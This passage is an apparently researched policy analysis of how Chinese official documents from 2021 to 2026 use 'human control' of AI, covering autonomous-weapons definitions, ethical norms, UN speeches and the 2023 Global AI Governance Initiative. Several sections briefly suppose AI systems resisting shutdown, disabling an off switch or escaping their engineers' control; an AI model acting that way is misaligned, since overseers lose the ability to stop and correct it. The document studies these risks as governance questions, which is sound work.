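Other governments have proposed prohibiting a weapon if it fails a single requirement. According to Mako, a group of countries including Argentina, the Philippines and Uruguay proposed a protocol in 2023 to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In September 2025, 39 states called for negotiations on prohibiting, among other things, systems that lack human control appropriate to the context. Both prohibitions would cover the drone without a receiver.

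### China's reply to its critics

Mako calls China's line "remarkably narrow" and points out that it excludes many emerging weapons, including some that China is developing. The 2018 version drew the same criticism. The scholars quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* found that the definition set an "extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. When they raised this in interviews, Chinese delegates did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

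The delegates may well be right about the technology, but their answer covers only one of the five features. A weapon could operate without any oversight and still fall outside the ban because it is selective, cannot learn, or has an abort command that nobody is monitoring.

China's written defence is that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence capabilities and even their right to use the technology peacefully. This is a valid argument against banning all autonomy, because a warship's guns may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and requiring a person to approve every shot could leave too little time to save the ship. But it is not a reason to require all five features before prohibiting a weapon. Countries could, for example, ban every lethal weapon that nobody can stop and still allow the warship's guns.

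China's security interests probably explain part of the gap. According to Mako, Beijing's position leaves room for the Chinese military's ambitions in AI, and China reveals very little about its required legal reviews of new weapons. Mako adds that other major powers are similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

### Suspension as a form of control

Specialists distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each strike, and a person "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can intervene. Mako places China's position closer to "on the loop". The 2022 paper supports this, since China requires that people be able to suspend a weapon but doesn't require them to approve its targets. Mako also says China demands "meaningful human control", but that phrase doesn't appear in the Chinese papers of 2021, 2022 or 2025.

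The power to suspend is more useful when a supervisor has time to notice a mistake and stop it, as with a slow patrol boat. If a hundred drones each pick a target and strike within seconds, the supervisor can stop the next wave but not the one already in the air.

Taken literally, though, "at any time" is a demanding condition, because people can only suspend a weapon they can communicate with, and enemies jam radio signals. In the same paper, China says the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce dependence on human and external resources in military operations. This is most useful when communications fail. A drone that keeps fighting after it loses contact has this advantage, but nobody can suspend it. China does not say whether autonomy or the ability to suspend the weapon should take priority.

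Chinese military writers had already discussed the problem in two articles summarised in the same issue of CNA's newsletter. One, on the Chinese military's website, called for drones that could act independently if they lost contact with other forces. The other, in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, predicted that machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations while humans handled planning, final decisions and "top-level control". Neither article is official policy, but the second describes an arrangement much like the one the 2022 paper permits, with people in charge at the top and machines doing most of the fighting.

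The five features also bear on whether Chinese officials had runaway AI in mind. Two of them, the impossibility of termination and evolution beyond human expectations, describe a system that its operators can neither stop nor predict. That is very close to loss of control in the strict sense, and China included this description in a diplomatic paper in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that "human control" could refer to the behaviour of machines, but weaker evidence of concern about advanced AI in general, because the paper is about weapons and stresses harm to people on the battlefield.

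### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which echoed China's 2021 paper.

Here humans are to control a decision, whereas the 2022 paper is about controlling a weapon. The standard is also higher, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The power to suspend would come too late, so human control has to mean that a person decides beforehand. The United States and China therefore put a person in the loop for nuclear weapons, while China's papers on conventional weapons accept a person on the loop.

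The two leaders did not rule out all use of AI in the steps before the decision. An officer with a few minutes to act on a warning from software could approve a launch because the warning was false, and a human would still have made the decision. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

Still, it was a rare case of the two governments using "human control" for the same purpose. Numerous participants at UN talks in Geneva on military AI also insisted that humans, not machines, must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Some warned that AI in nuclear command systems could lead to escalation.

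### From the 2025 submission to September 2026

China's April 2025 submission to the UN, a response to a General Assembly resolution on military AI, does not mention nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control", but without the clause on suspension or the five features. The ministry also moved this requirement from technological security, where it had been in 2021, to a "people-centered approach", in the same sentence as the principle that humans bear final responsibility.

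In its new context, the phrase is as much about accountability as about engineering. A commander can be responsible for a weapon without being able to stop it, as a gunner is for a shell in flight. China does not appear to have abandoned suspension, because the ministry refers to the 2021 paper with approval, and Mako found the five-feature test unchanged in China's contributions to the expert group during 2025. But the newer document is vaguer about what control requires.

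Later speeches were mostly shorter and no more precise. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu linked human control with preventing lethal autonomous weapons, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons*. In the sense China gave the term in 2018, "lethal autonomous weapons" covers only systems with all five features, though most listeners would take it to cover any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets.

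The defence ministry's warning about "technological runaway" in March 2026 was more vivid. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) says the ministry was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang Bin, speaking for the ministry, said that the dystopia of *The Terminator*, a film in which machines wage war on humanity, "could one day come true", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. A Chinese official was therefore willing to name machines turning on people as a danger of military AI. But Jiang was criticising a rival's conduct, and a reference to a film suited that purpose better than a definition would have.

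Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The summary includes no test for whether a weapon meets this standard.

In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. The brief account in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes no remark about human control to Sun. Both dangers concern relations between governments and could arise even if operators on both sides kept control of every weapon. The foreign ministry had raised the same worries in its 2021 paper, in a different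 part from its discussion of human control.

### The treaty talks in 2026

China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", which, according to Mako, means after countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, it abstained when 156 states backed a UN resolution urging the expert group to finish its work on the elements of an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution. That month, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for the subject.

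The convention's members met again in November 2026 and failed to open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that treaty supporters made concessions through the final night. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Jurist also reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate.

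The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and its members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The drafters will have to say which weapons it covers and how much human control it requires. If they adopt China's 2022 test, the ban will not cover a weapon that does not learn, even if nobody can stop it.

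## 2021 and 2022: "always under human control" moves from ethics rules to diplomacy

The phrase "always under human control" appeared in a domestic document about ordinary AI products ten months before China applied it to weapons. On 25 September 2021, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, the expert body behind the 2019 principles, published its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. The committee wanted to spell out those principles in more detail for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. According to the announcement, the committee took account of public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

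### Control as a set of rights

The phrase comes at the end of the fourth of six basic norms in Article 3, under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). The committee first says that humans should have full power to make their own decisions. It then lists three rights:

- to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
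- to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time.

After a comma, it adds 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". CSET's English translation makes this clause a separate sentence, so it looks like an additional, more general duty. In the Chinese, it is in the same sentence as the rights, and the natural reading is that AI stays under human control because people have those rights.

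English versions differ on two other points. CSET's translation includes a right to "terminate" a system, but the Chinese word, 中止, means to suspend or break off. (The word for "terminate", 终止, has the same pronunciation.) Global Government Forum's *China unveils AI ethics code* (2021) quotes a version that uses "suspend" but keeps AI under "meaningful human control". The Chinese has no equivalent of "meaningful", so the committee had not adopted the phrase scholars use in debates about autonomous weapons.

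The first two rights protect users from companies that give them no way to opt out of AI. Someone who doesn't want an algorithm to choose their news, for example, should be able to turn it off. Under Article 16, suppliers should inform users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. Rebecca Arcesati said in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* that the norms were "a clear message to tech giants" whose business depends on recommendation algorithms.

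The right to suspend a system goes further. Closing an app does not stop its recommendation system for other users, and a city would not let each driver switch off its traffic control. The committee gives the right to "humans" (人类) without specifying which ones. Article 17 requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in AI systems in accordance with laws and rules, so presumably only some people have the authority to stop a shared system.

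The committee implicitly requires AI systems to obey a stop command, because a right to stop a system is worthless if the system doesn't stop. A model that disabled its own off switch would therefore breach the norms. This is the best argument for reading Article 3 as covering loss of control. The reading also fits a later Chinese definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), where Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, counts an AI system as out of control if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene, or if it does not pursue the goals they intended.

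People can lose the ability to intervene for many reasons, such as a faulty button, an unhelpful supplier or a badly designed menu. The norms mention "systemic failures" and design defects, but they never describe a system that resists attempts to stop it.

### Was the phrase new in 2021?

Neither the 2017 plan nor the 2019 principles contain the phrase. The last sentence of the principles also begins with 确保人工智能始终, "ensure that AI always", but the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence went on to say that AI should develop in a direction that benefits humanity. In January 2021, eight months before the norms, a national standards committee issued guidelines on the ethical risks of AI. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, these guidelines were meant to make AI "safe and controllable". SESEC's summary doesn't mention human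 control, but it is short and could easily have omitted the phrase. The norms are therefore the earliest known official use, though there may be an earlier one.

The new phrase resembles the 2019 sentence, which was about the risks of "future, more advanced AI". But the committee dropped the reference to more advanced AI from the norms, so the phrase does not look like a response to that concern. Article 8 of the norms deals with the potential risks of AI's development in general. In it, the committee called for research, systematic monitoring and assessment, an early warning mechanism, and a better capacity to control and handle ethical risks. The committee put human control in a different article, with users' rights.

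The norms don't mention existential risk, and under Article 3, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. Arcesati told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese state was thinking about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks", which may well have been true of some officials. Article 12 is better evidence of concern about how AI systems behave. In it, the committee repeats the technical qualities it wanted in 2019 and adds that AI should gradually become "verifiable" and "predictable". An unpredictable system is harder to control, whether it is a very capable agent or a credit-scoring model whose score for the same customer changes each day.

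### The phrase in the November 2022 position paper

In March 2022, the central offices of the party and the government issued the *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance*. They wanted China to promote ethical governance globally and contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions". The foreign ministry's position paper on AI ethics, which Li Song presented in Geneva that November, did this for AI. Zeng Yi, a member of the committee that issued the 2021 norms, writes in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022) that the position paper drew on China's own experience, and he lists the norms among the national guidelines behind it.

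The ministry used both formulas in the paper. "Safe, reliable, controllable" is in the introduction, as a general aim. The newer formula is in the part on research and development, in what appears to be its first diplomatic use for AI in general. In AGORA's copy, governments should require research and development bodies to:

- strengthen their self-discipline;
- build ethics into the whole research process;
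- "avoid premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences";
- ensure that AI is always under human control.

The first two items closely follow Article 10 of the norms. That article ends with a ban on unethical research by developers, which the ministry replaced with the items on premature use and human control. This moved the phrase from a list of people's rights to a list of developers' duties.

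The ministry's paper leaves out the rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it or suspend a system. In the part on using AI, the ministry calls for privacy protection, training, emergency mechanisms and a ban on unlawful uses. It also wants the public to have "rights of knowledge and meaningful participation".

A passage about power changed in a similar way. In Article 7 of the norms, the committee called for clear limits on the power of those who manage AI, including regulators, and forbade them to misuse it. In the 2022 paper, governments are to clarify the "power boundaries of AI-related entities". This phrase could still cover public bodies, but governments now draw the boundaries, and the paper does not explicitly ban the abuse of official power.

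### "Premature use" and worst cases

"Premature" suggests that a technology may be acceptable later, once it is ready. The ministry does not explain how developers should test for readiness or who decides. Its warning would apply equally to a laboratory that gives a powerful model access to the internet before anyone knows how to restrain it and to a hospital that relies on diagnostic software before completing trials. The hospital's software could injure patients while remaining entirely under its operators' control.

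The ministry's request in the 2022 paper that governments "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" probably corresponds to 底线思维, literally "bottom-line thinking", since the surrounding passage closely tracks Article 8 of the norms, where the committee used that expression. Bottom-line thinking means preparing for the worst outcome, whether or not that is a catastrophe. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which reproduces the summary of a 2023 study by Concordia Consulting, several leading Chinese experts have applied the idea to AI risk, and it resembles the precautionary principle in European policy. However, in its sentence on worst-case scenarios, the ministry asks governments to identify "potential ethical risks", and it gives no example of a worst case.

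When Chinese officials explained their concerns, they mostly talked about people abusing AI. The first point in China Justice Observer's summary, *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications*, is that misuse and abuse may undermine human dignity, violate rights, worsen discrimination and disrupt legal systems. The summary also lists effects on government administration, national defence, social stability and global governance. Apart from defence, these wider effects largely repeat the State Council's list from 2017. In *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, a *China Daily* report, Wang (2022) similarly quotes Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, as saying that AI could cause serious ethical problems "once abused". Li Song was less specific in Geneva, saying, according to Xinhua, that AI had brought uncertainty that might lead to global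 challenges and "even fundamental ethical concerns".

### From users' choices to developers' duties

| Question | Ethical norms, 2021 | Position paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | People, especially users, with help from suppliers | Developers, as governments require |
| What? | Whether to use a service, and whether a system keeps running | AI during research and development |
| Which failure? | Loss of choice, bias, privacy leaks, defects, misuse | Misuse and abuse, unspecified "serious consequences" |
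| By what means? | Refusal, withdrawal, suspension, emergency plans | Self-discipline, ethics reviews, early warning, rules graded by risk |

The 2022 paper is somewhat easier to reconcile with the loss-of-control reading because it shifts control from users to developers. Developers could find and correct dangerous behaviour before release, whereas a user who can decline a chatbot has no influence over how its makers train the next model. The ministry also asked developers to work on the "controllability" of algorithms throughout their research.

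The November paper, however, is vaguer about what control consists of. In the norms, and again in the weapons paper of July 2022, "always under human control" came with an ability to suspend the system at any time. The November paper does not require this, so a developer could satisfy an ethics committee and still have no reliable way to shut its model down.

Neither the norms nor the ethics paper describes an AI system resisting control. The diplomats could have described one, because four months earlier they had written about weapons that nobody could stop and that might learn beyond human expectations. Leaving it out in November suggests that they did not see this as a problem for AI in general, or did not consider it urgent enough to include. This would have been normal at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Li presented the paper. According to the Concordia summary, some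 leading Chinese experts had expressed worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but the subject became a common topic of debate only in 2023.

### An ethics paper at a weapons meeting

The paper's advice on data quality and public education was odd for its audience, the November 2022 meeting on conventional weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper among the meeting's working papers, along with one on incendiary weapons.

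Bureaucracy partly explains the choice of a disarmament meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists its AI positions under its Department of Arms Control, on a web page titled *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The 2022 paper is the oldest item there, and the list also includes later texts on general AI governance and on helping other countries develop AI. If arms control officials were responsible for AI diplomacy, a disarmament meeting was a convenient place to present their views. The meeting also had an agenda item on "emerging issues", and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists China as the first speaker under it.

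In its December 2021 paper on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named ethics as one of three areas of concern, along with strategic security and rules on governance, and urged countries to follow national or regional ethical norms. The ministry referred back to this appeal in its 2022 ethics paper before giving its advice, so it could present the paper to the same group of states as a continuation of the same work.

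"Always under human control" in the 2022 paper can therefore be read as a statement about weapons. China Justice Observer called the paper military in its headline. Stronger support comes from the Chinese government, which told the convention's members in November 2025 that its papers on military AI and on ethics both put forward proposals "for regulating the Military Applications of AI".

The paper's content, however, suggests that it is about AI in general. The ministry's advice covers AI products and services, personal data, biased algorithms and training for users, with no rules for commanders or weapons. Zeng also treated the paper as a general one. The 2025 description is best understood as diplomacy, since a government that wants credit for its work on military AI has reason to count every paper it submitted to the weapons forum. The ministry may have expected its ethical advice to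 apply to military AI too, but nothing in the paper limits human control to that field.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs next used the wording in the 2023 Initiative, which supports the general reading because it was not written for a weapons forum. The Initiative repeats the passage on "responsibilities and power boundaries" nearly word for word. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it also gives research and development bodies the same duty to keep AI under human control.

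## 2023: the Security Council speech and the Global AI Governance Initiative

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, eight months after China presented its ethics paper in Geneva. ChatGPT had come out in between. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the council that even the designers of such systems did not know where their breakthrough might lead. Britain, which was preparing an AI safety summit for the autumn, chaired the meeting.

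Two guests spoke before the diplomats. One was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. According to the English record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he warned that AI could be misused, since a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. He also warned that AI systems are unpredictable because their developers do not understand how they work.

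Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist from the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, was much blunter in giving a personal view. Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that Zeng had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk two months earlier.

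Some of the diplomats spoke in similar terms. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that certain models had shown abilities beyond the "understanding and control of their creators", and proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. In the Chinese-language UN record, Ecuador's representative raised the alignment problem, or how to ensure that AI serves people and does not destroy them. Governments that wanted to warn the council about AI escaping control could evidently do so plainly.

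### Zhang Jun's speech

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, praised the guests' insights but did not mention extinction, superintelligence or alignment. Zhang began with AI's benefits in fields such as scientific research and health care, then turned to concerns about privacy, false information, inequality and jobs. The State Council had listed some of these concerns in 2017. Zhang then discussed the threat to international peace from misuse of AI, especially by terrorists and extremists. Zhang called AI a double-edged sword and said that whether it is good or evil depends on how people use and regulate it.

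The rest of the speech had five points: ethics, safety and controllability, fair access for developing countries, openness, and peaceful use. Under safety and controllability, Zhang called for:

- ways to warn of risks and respond to them;
- no "risks beyond human control" (超出人类掌控的风险);
- no machines that kill autonomously (机器自主杀人);
- testing and evaluation over AI's whole life cycle, so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments";
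- clear accountability at leading technology companies, which should avoid developing or using risky technologies that may do serious harm.

The second item is less clear than it looks, because Zhang said that the risks, rather than the AI itself, must not exceed human control. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus and then released it, the spread of the virus would be a risk beyond human control, even though the chatbot had done exactly what its users wanted.

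The stop button is harder to explain as a measure against misuse. It helps against a system that is still running and doing damage, but if someone has used a chatbot to make a virus, switching off the chatbot will not stop the virus. Zhang also wanted people to "have the ability" to press the button, which they would lose if a model disabled it. However, a stop button is just as useful for a trading program with a bug, and Zhang did not say which kind of system might need stopping.

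Taken literally, the ban on autonomous killing is stricter than China's weapons paper of July 2022, which accepted highly autonomous weapons as long as people could suspend them. Zhang probably did not intend a new policy, because China already disapproved of machines that kill with no human involvement at any point.

Zhang discussed terrorists before the five points and military misuse in the fifth. In that point, Zhang opposed using AI to seek military hegemony or violate other countries' sovereignty, and urged countries to avoid the abuse and malicious use of AI weapons. The point on controllability mentions neither terrorists nor hostile states. This suggests that Zhang saw controllability as more than a defence against bad users, even though Zhang spoke more about how AI is used than about machines escaping human control.

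In the speech's point on ethics, Zhang wanted to prevent AI from becoming a 脱缰的野马, a wild horse that has slipped its reins. The image of lost control could mislead a foreign reader, because the phrase is a stock Chinese expression for anything that gets out of hand. Zhang proposed ethical norms, laws and policies suited to each country, which restrain the people who build and use AI.

### "Stop" and "pause" in the UN record

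Zhang spoke in Chinese, so the Chinese-language record has his original words and the English record has the UN's translation. China also released its own English version, which AGORA keeps as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). The versions differ in a few places that are relevant to control.

| Chinese original | UN's English | China's English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | "safety and controllability" | "safety and controllability" |
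| 停止键 | "pause button" | "stop button" |
| 脱缰的野马 | "running away from us like a wild horse" | "runaway wild horse" |
| 误用，或被恐怖分子、极端势力滥用 | "misuse or abuse of AI by terrorist or extremist forces" | "misuse of AI or abuse by terrorist or extremist forces" |

"Stop" is the correct translation of 停止, since the usual word for "pause" is 暂停. The difference matters because a pause implies that the system will start again. In July 2023, "pause" could also have led English readers to think Zhang was endorsing something like the six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models that an open letter had called for four months earlier. The Chinese refers to halting AI at a critical moment.

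In the last row, China's English version is again closer to the original. The Chinese text mentions both misuse of AI (误用), which anyone could do by accident, and abuse of it (滥用) by terrorists or extremists. The UN's translator attributed both to terrorists and extremists.

The UN's press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, covers Zhang's remarks on the double-edged sword, ethics and corporate responsibility, but leaves out his remarks on risks beyond human control and the stop button. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety closely, highlighted the omitted lines.

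### The Initiative of October 2023

Three months later, on 18 October, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's international infrastructure programme. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, points out that this was two weeks before the British summit and helped China set the tone. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the text, according to IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which cites the South China Morning Post.

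The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven proposals. Both official wordings are in it, but far apart and with different jobs.

The preamble of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says in its English version that countries should cooperate on frameworks and standards to make AI technologies "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese version uses nouns instead of adjectives, including 可控性 ("controllability"), and says that countries should continually raise these qualities. The initiative therefore treats controllability as a matter of degree. It also adds a fourth quality, fairness, which has little to do with whether people can stop an AI system.

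In Chinese, this passage begins with 我们重申 ("we reaffirm"), where the English has "We call on". The Chinese wording correctly presents the idea as existing policy. In the July speech, Zhang had quoted a Chinese security paper from February 2023 on building a governance framework and standards "with broad consensus", and the Initiative repeats that phrase almost exactly.

"Always under human control" comes in the fifth proposal. The proposal first calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for management that treats different categories of AI differently. It then gives research and development bodies (研发主体) four tasks in a single sentence:

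1. improve the explainability and predictability of AI;
2. make data more authentic and accurate;
3. ensure that AI always remains under human control;
4. build trustworthy AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

Human control is all or nothing here, unlike controllability in the preamble. A developer can make steady progress on explainability, but AI that is under human control most of the time is not "always" under it. This makes human control the most demanding item on the list. It is also the hardest to check, because the Initiative doesn't say what developers must be able to do to a system for it to count as under control.

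Explainability and predictability are properties of a system, regardless of who uses it. Engineers who can predict what a model will do are more likely to notice when it behaves differently, and if they can trace its decisions, they have a better chance of correcting it. The qualities in the fourth item come from the passage on controllability in the 2019 governance principles. That passage responded to ordinary engineering problems.

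The sentence is addressed only to those who research and develop AI, so it does not cover those who run it after release. The fourth proposal encourages open-source AI, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer switch off the copies. "Human control" could still exist if each person running a copy controls it, but the developer could not ensure that. The drafters may not have seen a conflict, or may have thought mainly of AI that stays on a company's own servers.

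### Misuse, sovereignty and weapons

The Initiative covers misuse separately in its third proposal, under which countries should work together against the misuse and malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. Under the same proposal, all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible with military AI. The Initiative does not mention controlling weapons, so its sentence on human control cannot be just a shortened version of China's position in the weapons talks.

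Under the second proposal, countries that provide AI products and services abroad should respect the sovereignty of the receiving country and obey its laws. Only the Chinese text adds that they should accept the jurisdiction of those laws (接受他国法律管辖). In the English version, China also opposes "using AI technologies" to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Chinese wording is 利用人工智能技术优势, "exploiting superiority in AI technology", which is aimed more clearly at countries with a technological lead, presumably the United States above all.

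The English version of the first proposal also mistranslates 社会安全, which means the safety or security of society. It says that AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", which sounds like a reference to welfare payments. Chinese officials had connected AI with social stability since 2017, and the Chinese phrase continues that concern.

Much of the Initiative therefore concerns control over people, companies and information. It also includes proposals on privacy, discrimination and ethical review, none of which depends on a machine disobeying anyone. None of these parts contains the phrase "always under human control". If the drafters had intended it as a general term for regulating the use of AI, the second and third proposals would have been natural places for it.

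### What the drafters kept and left out

Much of the Initiative comes from the ethics paper of November 2022, including the passages on putting ethics first, ethical review and "power boundaries". The table compares both texts with Zhang's speech on the points most closely related to human control.

| Point | Ethics paper, November 2022 | Zhang's speech, July 2023 | Initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
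| Human control | Governments require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans" | No risks beyond human control | Developers keep AI always under human control |
| Stopping a system | Not mentioned | A stop button for critical moments | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Evaluation of products and services before use | Testing over the whole life cycle | Testing according to level of risk |
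| Dangerous technology | Avoid premature use | Avoid development or use | Not mentioned |
| Warning | Early warning, worst-case scenarios | Warning and response mechanisms | "Rapid and effective response" only |
| Misuse | Ban on uses that break laws or ethical rules | Terrorists, extremists, military abuse | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime |
| Other countries' sovereignty | Joint research follows partners' ethics rules | No military use of AI to undermine sovereignty | AI exports follow local law; no interference through AI |

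In his July speech, Zhang described something that could go wrong and a way to stop it, but did not use the phrase "always under human control". The October Initiative uses the phrase without describing a danger or a way to stop it, so readers have to rely on the speech to interpret what China meant. That reading is reasonable because Zhang represented the same government on the same subject, but it is not certain because the Initiative does not refer to the speech.

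The Initiative's most significant omission is probably Zhang's advice on dangerous technology. In 2022 the foreign ministry had warned developers against using certain technologies too early. Zhang went further and told leading companies not to develop technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Of the measures in the table, only this one could prevent a company from building a system too dangerous to control. The October Initiative drops it and instead opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' development of AI.

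The Initiative also changed who is responsible for enforcement. The ethics paper begins its paragraphs on research with "Governments should require", whereas the Initiative addresses developers directly. This may only have been a way to shorten the sentence. The preceding sentence, on managing AI by risk and category, still gives government a role, but the Initiative does not say what happens to a developer that fails to keep its AI under control.

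The audience may be part of the explanation. Xi was offering principles to a forum of partner countries, many of them more interested in access to AI than in its most extreme dangers, and general wording attracts more supporters. A stop button also raises the question of who may press it. To a country that rents its AI from a foreign company, a button controlled by that company could look like a threat to sovereignty rather than a safeguard.

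### Two readings of one sentence

The sentence's wording and position are the main reasons to read it as a guard against loss of control. It concerns control of AI itself and gives responsibility to those who can shape AI's behaviour. The task appears alongside making AI more predictable, and separately from preventing misuse by criminals or foreign governments. The preamble acknowledges "unpredictable risks", and China's ambassador had recently spoken of a stop button. A developer whose model escaped its engineers would plainly have failed to keep AI under human control.

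Remarks at the British summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November, strengthen this case. According to AI Safety in China, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, referred to the Initiative there and called for ensuring that AI remains under human control. Wu also called for managing technological risks and giving developing countries more say, so human control was one of several points, but Wu clearly considered this sentence of the Initiative relevant to an audience that had come to discuss the dangers of very advanced AI.

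Those who favour the control-of-use reading can point to the summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave on the day of the announcement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It lists the Initiative's "core components" but leaves out the sentence on human control. It does mention controllability, as something that a system of risk-based testing would produce. On this account, AI becomes controllable when regulators sort it by risk and supervise it accordingly, as they might do with medicines or cars. The involvement of the internet regulator, which usually deals with content and data, is also consistent with this reading.

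The phrase's history is another reason not to read too much into it. It first appeared among users' rights in the 2021 norms, and the ministry had made it a duty for developers before ChatGPT came out. A drafter copying it from the ethics paper may not have been thinking about runaway AI. Concordia AI's October 2023 report, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, found that domestic AI safety standards mostly covered security and robustness. It also noted that China's top AI standards body had mentioned alignment in a 2023 document, which suggests that attention was beginning to shift.

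Both readings have something right, but the first explains the sentence better. The ministry's summary shows that human control was not the Initiative's main selling point, but it does not establish what the sentence means. The four tasks for developers concern how AI systems work, and the misuse and sovereignty clauses already cover most of what the sentence would mean on the control-of-use reading. But the Initiative does not single out very advanced AI or a system that resists its operators. The sentence most likely requires developers to stay in control of their systems' behaviour in general, which would cover a system escaping control as well as more ordinary failures.

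### Document A/78/565 and the resubmission of 2025

Zhang sent the Initiative to Guterres on 23 October 2023, five days after Xi's announcement, and asked the UN to circulate it. The UN published it a week later as General Assembly document A/78/565. Circulation gives every member state a citable text but does not require a vote, so publication does not mean that other countries accepted China's proposal.

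In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked for the Initiative to be circulated under five items of the General Assembly's agenda. Two are about technology for sustainable development. The others are about information security, the convention against biological weapons, and the use of information technology for crime. The last two fit the Initiative's clause on malicious use, although the Initiative never mentions biology. None of the five concerns conventional weapons, the subject of the meeting where China had presented the ethics paper. This is further evidence that China meant the Initiative to cover AI in general. The choice of items is little evidence of China's views on loss of control, because countries have to use existing agenda items.

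The UN gives the document's original language as English, so the version in its records has "We call on" instead of "we reaffirm", and "social security" instead of the safety of society. It also lacks the line about accepting other countries' jurisdiction. The sentence on human control is unchanged except for the added word "remains".

China used the Initiative's text again two years later. When a panel of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development met in Geneva on 17 November 2025, China submitted *Contribution by China* (2025), a collection of its AI policy texts. The Initiative comes first, in Chinese and English and with its wording unchanged, followed by a declaration and a capacity-building plan from 2024 and an action plan from 2025.

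The resubmission shows that the Chinese government still regarded the 2023 wording as current, even though AI systems had become far more capable. The Initiative influenced the three later texts unevenly. The four qualities in its preamble (safety, reliability, controllability and fairness) appear together again in the 2024 declaration and the 2025 action plan, but "always under human control" appears in no other text in the collection.

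## 2024 and 2025: domestic safety frameworks and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

China resubmitted the 2023 Initiative to the UN in November 2025, along with three newer diplomatic texts about AI. None of the three describes AI escaping human control, although a Chinese standards committee had by then described this in two safety frameworks. The difference needs explaining because the committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the same regulator that released the text of the Initiative.

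### The September 2024 framework

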